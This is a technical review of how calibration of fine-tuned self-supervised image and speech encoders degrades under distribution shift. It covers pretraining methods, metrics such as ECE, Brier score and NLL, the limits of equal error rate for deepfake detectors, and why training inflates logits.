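# Calibration under distribution shift in fine-tuned self-supervised encoders

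## Pretrained encoders, confidence and shifted inputs

A self-supervised encoder is a neural network that learns from unlabelled data, such as photographs or recorded speech, to turn each input into a vector of numbers, called its features. Engineers then use a much smaller set of labelled examples to adapt the encoder to a task, such as telling genuine speech from synthetic speech. The adapted model predicts a class for each new input and gives a probability for that class. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predictions are right. It tends to worsen under distribution shift, when the test inputs differ from the labelled examples. Accuracy usually falls faster than the stated probability, so the model becomes overconfident. Some encoders become far more overconfident than others, even when they perform similarly on clean data (test data from the same source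 as the labelled examples).

### Learning without labels

Self-supervised pretraining uses tasks whose answers come from the data itself instead of from human labels. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of such methods for images, groups them into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked-modelling families. Masked modelling covers two different tasks, predicting a category for a hidden piece of the input and reconstructing the piece itself.

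HuBERT is a speech encoder trained by masked prediction. Speech has no ready-made dictionary of sound units to predict, so Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) made a rough one in *HuBERT*. They ran a standard clustering algorithm over simple acoustic measurements of 960 hours of audiobook recordings and gave each short frame one of 100 cluster numbers. HuBERT then learned to predict the cluster numbers of masked frames from the surrounding audio. For a second round, Hsu and colleagues clustered HuBERT's own intermediate features into 500 groups and trained again on these better targets. The training relies more on the consistency of these crude labels than on their correctness.

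*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents the masked autoencoder (MAE), which cuts an image into patches and hides 75 percent of them. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels. The training loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The hidden share is this large because neighbouring patches resemble each other, and a network could fill small holes by extending lines and textures. After pretraining, He and colleagues discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

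Contrastive learning works by comparison. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each image yields two altered views through random cropping, colour distortion and blur. The network has to pick out a view's partner from all the other views in the batch. For views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

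$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the vector for a view, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. With 8,192 images in a batch, every view has one partner and 16,382 decoys. The choice of alterations matters a great deal. Crops of one photograph tend to share its colours, so with cropping alone a network can solve the puzzle by matching colour histograms. Colour distortion closes that shortcut, and it also rewards features that change little when the colours do.

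*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a self-distillation method that needs no negative examples. A student network and a teacher network of the same design receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so it needs no training signal of its own. Both networks could satisfy this objective by giving the same output for every image. To prevent that, DINO centres the teacher's outputs, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and sharpens them, which stops them from becoming uniform across dimensions.

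Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) later scaled up the DINO recipe in *DINOv3*, training a model with 7 billion parameters and applying it to many tasks with its weights frozen. They list robustness to input shifts among the advantages of self-supervised models. Robust features don't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities, so calibration under shift needs to be measured separately.

Few encoders are pretrained with only one objective. WavLM, another speech encoder, adds a denoising task to HuBERT's masked prediction, as *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) explains. Clay, an encoder for satellite images, learns mainly by reconstructing pixels, but a small term in its loss uses DINOv2, a separately pretrained image encoder, as a teacher. Encoders also differ in size and pretraining data, so comparing two of them rarely isolates the effect of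 the objective.

### From features to a probability

A pretrained encoder has no classes to choose from. The head supplies them. It is a small classifier that takes the feature vector $z$ and computes one score, a logit, for each class. A linear head computes $a = Wz + b$, where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ one offset per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

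$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model's confidence, which is the probability of its predicted class, is 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.87. The size of the logits can therefore change a model's confidence without changing its predictions or its accuracy.

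A two-class detector often has one logit $a$, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns into the probability of one class, such as fake speech. A logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The confidence is 0.88 in both cases, since a 0.12 probability of fake speech is a 0.88 probability of genuine speech.

Softmax and sigmoid produce a valid probability for any input, and neither formula contains a term for how unfamiliar the input is. Unfamiliarity can therefore lower confidence only by changing the features and, through them, the logits.

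### Adapting the encoder

The labelled data can train the head alone or the encoder as well. A linear probe is a linear head trained on a frozen encoder, which keeps its pretrained weights. *Towards generalisable and calibrated synthetic speech detection with self-supervised representations* (2023) detects fake speech this way, using logistic regression on top of a frozen speech encoder. Full fine-tuning updates the weights of both the encoder and the head, and the head is usually randomly initialised. A compromise is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune everything, so that the head is already trained when the encoder's weights begin to change.

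The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of encoder. On ImageNet, a large MAE encoder reaches 73.5 percent accuracy with a linear probe and 84.9 percent after full fine-tuning. Under distribution shift, this advantage can reverse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on ten image datasets with shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85 percent on clean data and 59 percent on shifted data, while linear probing averaged 83 and 66 percent. Probing followed by fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on clean data and 10 points on shifted data. The reversal requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features, or test data very close to the training data, full fine-tuning can be more accurate on both clean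 and shifted data. These figures all measure accuracy, so they don't show which method produces better confidence estimates.

In practice, the distinction between linear probing and fine-tuning is not sharp. When Hsu and colleagues fine-tune HuBERT for speech recognition, they keep the first layers, which read the raw waveform, frozen throughout, and train only the new output layer for an adjustable number of early steps. Caron and colleagues warn that the accuracy of both linear probes and fine-tuned models varies widely with settings such as the learning rate. Researchers therefore need to use one fixed training recipe before they can conclude much about the encoders they compare.

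### What calibration means

A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70 percent if it rains on about 70 in every 100 days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. Similarly, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches the true probability that its prediction is correct. In symbols, $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every value of $p$.

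A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is below its accuracy. The signed calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. A model with a mean confidence of 0.90 and 70 percent accuracy has a gap of +0.20. A model with a mean confidence of 0.80 and 95 percent accuracy has a gap of −0.15, and its users will double-check many correct answers.

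A model can be well calibrated without predicting well. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30 percent of days, and so gives a 30 percent chance every morning, is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case among 16 frozen encoders tested on satellite and aerial images. One was a baseline with random, untrained filters. On clean data, it was about ten points less accurate than the pretrained encoders but practically as well calibrated.

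### How test data can differ

Distribution shift covers several different changes, and each disturbs confidence in its own way.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or haze covers a field that a satellite photographs every week. Each input still belongs to one of the known classes, and a calibrated model's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy.

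Class frequencies may change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a detector calibrated on calls of which half are fake might give a call a 0.9 probability of being fake. If the same call came from a telephone line where 1 call in 100 is fake, the correct probability by Bayes' rule would be about 0.08, even though the audio and the encoder's features are identical.

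New classes are a harder case. A head with ten classes divides all its probability among those ten, so if the input belongs to an eleventh, every answer is wrong and any confidence is too high. The usual remedy is to detect such inputs and set them aside. Another kind of shift, concept shift, changes the correct label for the same input.

Real shifts tend to combine several changes. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all change at once, whereas in their mammography data only the scanner does. Most studies of calibration under shift have instead used artificial corruptions of clean images, which keep the labels fixed and let the experimenter control the severity.

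Corruptions come in severity grades, commonly from 1 to 5. Lehmann and colleagues base theirs on physical causes. Cloud covers roughly 20 percent of the image at grade 1 and all of it at grade 5. Motion blur averages each pixel over a horizontal strip 3 pixels wide at grade 1, then 5, 9, 15 and 21. For sensor noise, each grade adds more of the random error from counting light and reading out the detector. Grades are comparable only within one kind of corruption. Mean accuracy across the 16 encoders fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.66 under grade 3 blur, 0.34 under grade 3 cloud and 0.15 under grade 3 sensor noise.

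At the highest severity of a graded corruption, the image may no longer contain what the label depends on, as when cloud completely covers a field. The test then measures only whether confidence drops when the evidence is missing. Patterns that hold for synthetic corruptions also do not always hold for natural shifts, which is why Roschewitz and colleagues left synthetic corruptions out of their tests.

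### Confident errors and the rules that trust them

In security work, software usually processes a detector's score before any person sees it. A bank using a speech deepfake detector, for example, might let a caller through when the detector gives at least a 0.95 probability that the speech is genuine, send calls with middling scores to an employee, and block the rest. A synthetic voice that scores 0.99 would then get access to the account without an employee checking it. Employee review works as a fallback only if the detector is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong. Any later rule that combines the score with other signs of fraud also receives the overconfident score uncorrected.

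Equal error rate (EER), the field's usual measure of quality, does not reveal this weakness. EER is a detector's error at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. It depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing every score towards 0 or 1 while preserving that order leaves it unchanged. In *Do Compact SSL Backbones Matter for Audio Deepfake Detection?*, Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise EER for not showing how confidently a model fails under shift. The raw scores also may not be probabilities. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), which describes an entry in the ASVspoof 5 detection challenge, reports that its detectors' scores were poorly calibrated, so they were a poor basis for decisions that weigh probabilities against the consequences of errors.

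Adding an uncertainty figure does not necessarily help to catch confident errors. The detector with the frozen encoder and logistic regression outputs the entropy of its prediction as its uncertainty, which is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards zero as the probability nears 0 or 1. Because entropy is computed from that same probability, a fake that the detector scores as 99 percent genuine also gets a low uncertainty.

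Pretraining seems to improve calibration overall. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained encoders were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both clean and shifted data. But encoders with similar calibration on clean data can differ widely once the inputs shift. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery with encoders pretrained on ImageNet, using the two of their datasets where every encoder received the same colour images. On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.023 for the satellite group and 0.024 for the ImageNet group. Under grade 3 cloud, it was 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. Six of the seven ImageNet encoders had learned from labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision.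 But every encoder was frozen and every head was a linear probe trained by the same procedure, which suggests that the difference came from the features.

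## How miscalibration is measured

Measuring calibration requires many predictions, because it compares how confident a model was with how often it was right. A single prediction made with a confidence of 0.7 is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) identifies 82 major metrics for this comparison. Work on encoders under distribution shift mostly uses a few of them, and these can rank the same two models differently.

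### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To build one, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, run the model on labelled test data and record, for each input, the model's confidence and whether its prediction was correct. They then divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and sort the predictions into them. With ten bins, a prediction at confidence 0.83 goes into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the share of correct predictions and the average confidence:

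$$\mathrm{acc}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} r_i}{|B_m|}, \qquad \mathrm{conf}(B_m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B_m} p_i}{|B_m|}$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in the bin, $p_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Each bin becomes one point or bar on the diagram. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

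Lane recommends plotting each point in a reliability diagram at its bin's mean confidence rather than at the bin's centre. Suppose most predictions in the top bin have a confidence of about 0.99 and 95 percent of them are correct. A point plotted at the bin's centre, 0.95, would sit on the diagonal, although the model is overconfident by about 4 percentage points. Lane also adds error bars, because a bin with few predictions gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above it.

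### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take an invented model that makes 1,000 predictions on clean data and 1,000 on shifted data, using only three levels of confidence.

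| Confidence | Clean: predictions | Clean: accuracy | Shifted: predictions | Shifted: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.94 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.78 | 300 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.62 | 200 | 0.40 |

On clean data the gaps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.014. On shifted data it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24.

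Under the shift, the model makes 100 fewer predictions at 0.95 confidence and 100 more at 0.60, which lowers mean confidence from 0.87 to 0.835. Accuracy falls much further, from 0.86 to 0.595. If each confidence level had kept its clean accuracy, overall accuracy would have fallen only to about 0.83. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from lower accuracy within confidence levels. Predictions at 0.95, for example, are correct much less often than they were on clean data.

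ECE averages over bins, so it can be low even if one bin is poorly calibrated. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example it rises from 0.02 to 0.25. It depends on a single bin, so a few unlucky predictions in a sparse bin can determine the result.

ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction. On the shifted data, the gap is +0.24, equal to the ECE, because the model is overconfident at all three confidence levels. On clean data, it is +0.010, slightly smaller than the ECE of 0.014, because underconfidence at 0.60 offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

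Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel completely in the signed gap. If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80 percent accuracy, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and 70 percent accuracy, the signed gap is zero while the ECE is 0.10. The signed gap is therefore useful alongside ECE but can't replace it. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes another option, which is to compute separate indices for the overconfident and underconfident bins.

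### Bins and sample size

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that ECE also misses errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions at confidence 0.82, of which 92 are correct, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are correct. Confidence is 0.10 too low in the first group and 0.10 too high in the second. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

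Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they leave fewer predictions in each bin, so the measured accuracy is more likely to differ from the true accuracy by chance. ECE counts every such deviation as miscalibration, whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They gave a perfectly calibrated model the confidence scores typical of a real image classifier and measured its ECE a million times on random samples of 200 predictions, using 15 bins. The measured ECE was systematically well above the true error of zero.

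The same effect is large enough to explain the clean result in the worked example. With 600, 300 and 100 predictions at the three levels, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.014 from random variation in the labels alone. The model's clean ECE was also 0.014, so the 1,000 clean predictions contain no evidence of miscalibration. The shifted value of 0.24 is far too large to arise this way. Lane describes a general version of this check, consistency resampling, which repeatedly redraws the labels at random according to an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the redrawn data show the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get.

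The same problem arises in real studies. Lehmann and colleagues computed ECE with 15 bins, and three of their four classification datasets have only about 1,000 test images. On clean data, the average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.038 for the general-purpose encoders. Sampling noise probably accounts for part of both values, and the difference between them is weak evidence that either group is better calibrated. The much larger values under severe cloud are safer to interpret, since noise inflates the absolute gap in a bin only when it is strong enough to reverse the gap's sign, which is less likely when the gap is large.

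In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) separate the two sources of bias in ECE estimates: binning, which can only lower the estimate, and finite sample size, which can only raise it. The upward bias tends to be larger for less accurate models, because a bin's measured accuracy is noisiest when about half of its predictions are correct. Among image classifiers they fine-tuned on ImageNet, they found that the number of bins alone could determine whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. A ranking by ECE therefore needs checking with more than one binning scheme, especially when the models differ widely in accuracy.

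Bins can be equally wide or hold equal numbers of predictions. Modern classifiers make most of their predictions at high confidence, so, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains, equal-width binning puts nearly all the weight on a few top bins and leaves the others almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions give a less biased estimate. Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins of this kind, so their ECE values aren't directly comparable with those of Lehmann and colleagues.

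Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of bins automatically, by adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. In a test, their method led to the same choice of correction method as a more careful reference estimate for seven of ten classifiers, while standard ECE did so for three. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for test data from the same distribution as the training data, but it may fail under a severe shift.

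Every estimator of calibration error needs some assumptions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that without them, any estimator of squared calibration error has a worst-case error of at least $c(1-c)/2$ for models whose outputs cover a continuous range around some probability $c$. This bound is 0.125 at $c = 0.5$, and collecting more data does not reduce it. A finite sample rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so no sample could reveal whether accuracy jumps up and down between neighbouring confidence values.

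Real classifiers are unlikely to behave so erratically, and assuming that they don't is enough to make estimation possible. Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, has no bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the error of each by the error of the next:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(y_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(y_{(i+1)} - p_{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest confidence, and $y_{(i)}$ is 1 if that prediction was correct and 0 if not. For a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average to zero. Where a model is overconfident, neighbouring errors both tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE does not exceed the true squared error, and the two differ very little if the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly.

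*V-ECE* (2026) also avoids bins, by training a second model to predict how often the first is right. To estimate the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, the second model only has to identify whether the first is overconfident or underconfident on a given input. Where it gets this wrong, it adds error to the estimate in proportion to the true gap.

Even better estimators can't detect calibration errors that cancel out between different kinds of input at the same confidence. Suppose a speech detector gives every recording a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 95 percent of studio recordings and 65 percent of phone calls. It is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two. Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that splits each bin into two groups chosen to differ as much as possible in accuracy. Reporting calibration separately for each condition serves a similar purpose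 in studies of distribution shift.

### Scoring rules

A detector can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing between inputs. For example, if 90 percent of calls are genuine, it can do this by giving every call a 0.9 probability of being genuine. Corrupting the audio won't change its ECE, because its output does not depend on the audio. A low ECE under shift is therefore weak evidence of a good model unless its accuracy is also known.

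Proper scoring rules deal with this by scoring each prediction against its outcome. A rule is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, so a model has nothing to gain from exaggerating or hedging. The two most common are negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score (BS). Both are averages over all predictions, and for a single prediction they are

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\log p_y, \qquad \mathrm{BS} = \sum_{k} (p_k - t_k)^2$$

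Here $p_k$ is the model's predicted probability for class $k$, $y$ is the true class, and $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Lower values are better for both NLL and the Brier score. NLL depends only on the predicted probability of the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the $t_k$ values, and in this form it ranges from 0 to 2.

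The constant detector has an NLL of 0.33 and a Brier score of 0.18. A second detector gives 90 percent of calls a 0.98 probability of being genuine and the other 10 percent a probability of 0.18, and it is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Its ECE is also zero, but its NLL is 0.14 and its Brier score is 0.065. Both scores are lower because the second detector separates calls that are likely to be genuine from calls that are not.

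The Brier score combines two quantities, and a little algebra separates them. In a two-class task, if the model gives its predicted class a probability $p$ and is right with probability $q$, the expected score is

$$2(p - q)^2 + 2q(1 - q)$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero only when $p = q$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if confidence were perfectly calibrated. When the worked example is treated as a two-class task, its Brier score rises from 0.22 on clean data to 0.57 on shifted data. Miscalibration accounts for about a third of that rise. The rest comes from predictions that are less certain to be right, which correcting the confidence could not fix. A worse Brier score under shift therefore does not by itself prove worse calibration.

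NLL penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. In a two-class task, a wrong prediction has an NLL of 4.6 at confidence 0.99 and 9.2 at confidence 0.9999, and there is no upper limit. The Brier score for both errors is just under its maximum of 2. A few extreme mistakes can therefore dominate NLL, which makes it useful for detecting confident errors but unstable as a summary when there are very few of them.

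NLL and the Brier score usually improve as accuracy improves, but not always. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while its NLL on the test data got worse. The network gained accuracy at the expense of its probabilities. To compare models of different accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fit a line that predicts NLL or Brier score from error rate, then check whether each model scores better or worse than predicted.

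### Abstaining on uncertain inputs

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other inputs to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage, adding predictions from most to least confident. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises to the overall error rate at full coverage.

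Selective accuracy is one minus the risk at a chosen coverage. At 90 percent coverage, the model in the worked example discards its 100 least confident predictions, which raises its accuracy from 0.86 to 0.89 on clean data and from 0.595 to about 0.62 on shifted data. Accuracy improves on shifted data because the model's confidence still ranks its predictions in the right order. However, even if the model answered only the half of the shifted inputs on which it is most confident, 30 percent of its answers would be wrong.

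Lehmann and colleagues use this measure at 90 percent coverage, together with the excess area under the risk-coverage curve. The excess is the area above that of an ideal ordering, which ranks every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. For their frozen encoders with linear probes, the average excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under grade 3 cloud, so confidence became much worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Under sensor noise, the excess fell again beyond grade 2. The fall wasn't a recovery, because accuracy was already below 0.3, and when almost every prediction is wrong, even a perfect ordering can't lower the risk much.

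The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences. A model with confidence 0.99 on every correct prediction and 0.95 on every wrong one would have an ideal curve, even if it made many errors and was therefore badly overconfident. Its users would benefit only if they knew to set the cut-off between 0.95 and 0.99. A cut-off chosen on clean data is not guaranteed to be in the right place after a shift. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.9 accepts answers that are 94 percent accurate before the shift and 70 percent accurate after it.

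Accuracy can matter more than calibration when choosing a model. Minderer and colleagues compared the total penalty for errors and abstentions for two fine-tuned image classifiers on clean data. One had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower penalty at every abstention rate up to 70 percent. This is unsurprising given the small difference in ECE, and it doesn't carry over to a shift that adds 0.2 or more to one model's ECE and much less to another's.

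### Why equal error rate misses overconfidence

Equal error rate (EER) depends only on the order of a detector's scores. Suppose a speech detector flags a recording as fake when its score $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If we replace every score with $g(s)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then $g(s) > g(t)$ exactly when $s > t$, so the threshold $g(t)$ flags the same recordings as before. The detector can therefore reach the same pairs of false-alarm and miss rates, and its EER, the value at which the two rates are equal, is unchanged.

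For example, a detector might be tested on a set in which half the recordings are fake. It gives every recording a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of being fake and is right 90 percent of the time for both real and fake speech. It is perfectly calibrated, with an EER of 10 percent. If its outputs were 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the EER would still be 10 percent, but the ECE would rise from zero to 0.099 and the NLL from 0.33 to 0.69, about the same NLL as a detector that always outputs 0.5.

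EER also stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. If a new microphone adds 3 to every logit, the detector's two outputs become about 0.99 and 0.69. Their order is unchanged, so the EER stays at 10 percent, but a bank that flags everything above 0.5 would now flag every caller. EER doesn't reflect this problem because it is computed at a new threshold chosen using the test labels, and the bank has no labels for its incoming calls.

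A detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold, and contains more information than the EER. Roelofs and colleagues note that the slope of this curve is related to the calibration curve. If the ROC curve bends in only one direction, higher scores always mean a higher chance that the recording is fake. An order-preserving correction could then calibrate the scores, but the ROC curve doesn't show whether they are already calibrated.

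### Mean predictive entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes. For a single input it is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Mean predictive entropy is the average of $H$ over all inputs. With $K$ classes, it ranges from zero, when every prediction puts all its probability on one class, to $\log K$, when every prediction spreads probability equally across the classes. It doesn't use labels, so engineers can monitor it on unlabeled live data, but it can't measure calibration on its own.

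Low entropy indicates overconfidence only when a model's accuracy is lower than its confidence. In a two-class task, a model that always predicts with confidence 0.95 has a mean entropy of 0.20, and it is perfectly calibrated if it is right 95 percent of the time. A model that always predicts with confidence 0.80 has a higher mean entropy, 0.50, but is overconfident if it is right only 65 percent of the time.

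Comparing entropy with NLL makes this exact. In a two-class task, for predictions with confidence $p$ and accuracy $q$, the difference is

$$\mathrm{NLL} - H = (p - q)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For any $p$ above 0.5 the logarithm is positive, so the difference has the same sign as the calibration gap. It is positive when the model is overconfident, zero when it is calibrated and negative when it is underconfident. In the worked example, the mean entropy rises from 0.34 on clean data to 0.38 on shifted data, while the NLL rises from 0.36 to 0.87. The difference therefore grows from about 0.03 to 0.49. The model is less confident on the shifted data, but its confidence has fallen far too little to match its loss of accuracy, which the entropy alone would not show.

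Researchers sometimes treat entropy as a measure of calibration. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on encoders for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported ECE, a reliability diagram or a Brier score. One paper came closest by stating, without a supporting measurement, that its model's higher entropy made the predictions more calibrated. Higher entropy would improve the calibration of an overconfident model but worsen that of an underconfident one.

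## Why confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

Under a distribution shift, a model's confidence usually falls, but by less than its accuracy. The head computes confidence with weights learned from the labelled training data, and those weights stay the same when the inputs change. Whether confidence falls as far as accuracy therefore depends on how the shift changes the features.

### What a logit measures

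For a two-class linear head with one logit, the formula $a = w \cdot z + b$ can also be written as

$$a = \|w\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta + b$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, $\|z\|$ is the length of the feature vector, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose $b$ is zero, the weights have length 4, the features have length 2 and the angle is 60 degrees. The logit is then 4 and the confidence is 0.98. A corruption that halves the length of the features lowers the confidence to 0.88, and one that turns them to 90 degrees lowers it to 0.5. If a corruption changes neither the length nor the angle, the confidence stays at 0.98, even if the image has become unrecognizable.

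The head's decision boundary is the set of features with a logit of zero. A feature vector lies at a distance of $|a|/\|w\|$ from it, so confidence depends only on this distance and the length of the weight vector, not on how close the features are to those of any training example. Suppose a head has weights $(3, 0)$ and no offset, and the second feature always lies between −1 and 1 in its training examples. The head gives the feature vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 500)$ the same logit, 6, and the same confidence, 0.998, although the second vector is unlike anything in the training data. With more classes, the difference between any two logits likewise doesn't depend on how close the features are to those of any training example.

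### Why training enlarges the logits

Engineers usually train the head with cross-entropy loss, which is the NLL on the training data. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the head's output is $a$, the loss for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-ya})$. The product $ya$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Doubling the weights and the offset doubles every margin without changing any prediction. If every training prediction is correct, this lowers the loss on every example. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a margin of 4 gives 0.018 and a margin of 8 gives 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so scaling up the weights and the offset again would still lower it slightly.

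This happens whenever the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear head classifies all of them correctly. Small labelled sets are often separable. With 500 examples and 1,024 features per example, the feature vectors will usually be linearly independent. For any choice of logits for the examples, there is then a set of weights that produces them, even if the labels are random.

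Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. After $t$ steps of gradient descent on separable data, they are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. For the training examples closest to the boundary, training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the margin. The direction of the weights converges while their length keeps growing, a distinction that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also emphasizes. Late in training, predictions therefore change little while confidence continues to rise. Other optimizers, such as Adam, can converge to a different direction, but any method that drives the loss towards zero must enlarge the margins.

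The theorem applies directly to a linear probe without regularization, since the probe's features are fixed. It covers deep networks only in special cases, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the length of the weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5. Validation error fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 percent, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Soudry and colleagues advise against stopping training just because validation loss rises, since the model isn't making more errors. This is good advice for accuracy, but it ignores the harm to calibration.

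*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) separated the test images that a network classified correctly from those it got wrong. Late in training, the average NLL of the correct group kept falling, and the overall NLL rose only because the network grew more confident in its mistakes. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) attributes this kind of overconfidence to the length of the logit vector. Longer logit vectors lower the cross-entropy on training examples that the network already classifies correctly, but the same weights produce longer logit vectors on test examples that it gets wrong.

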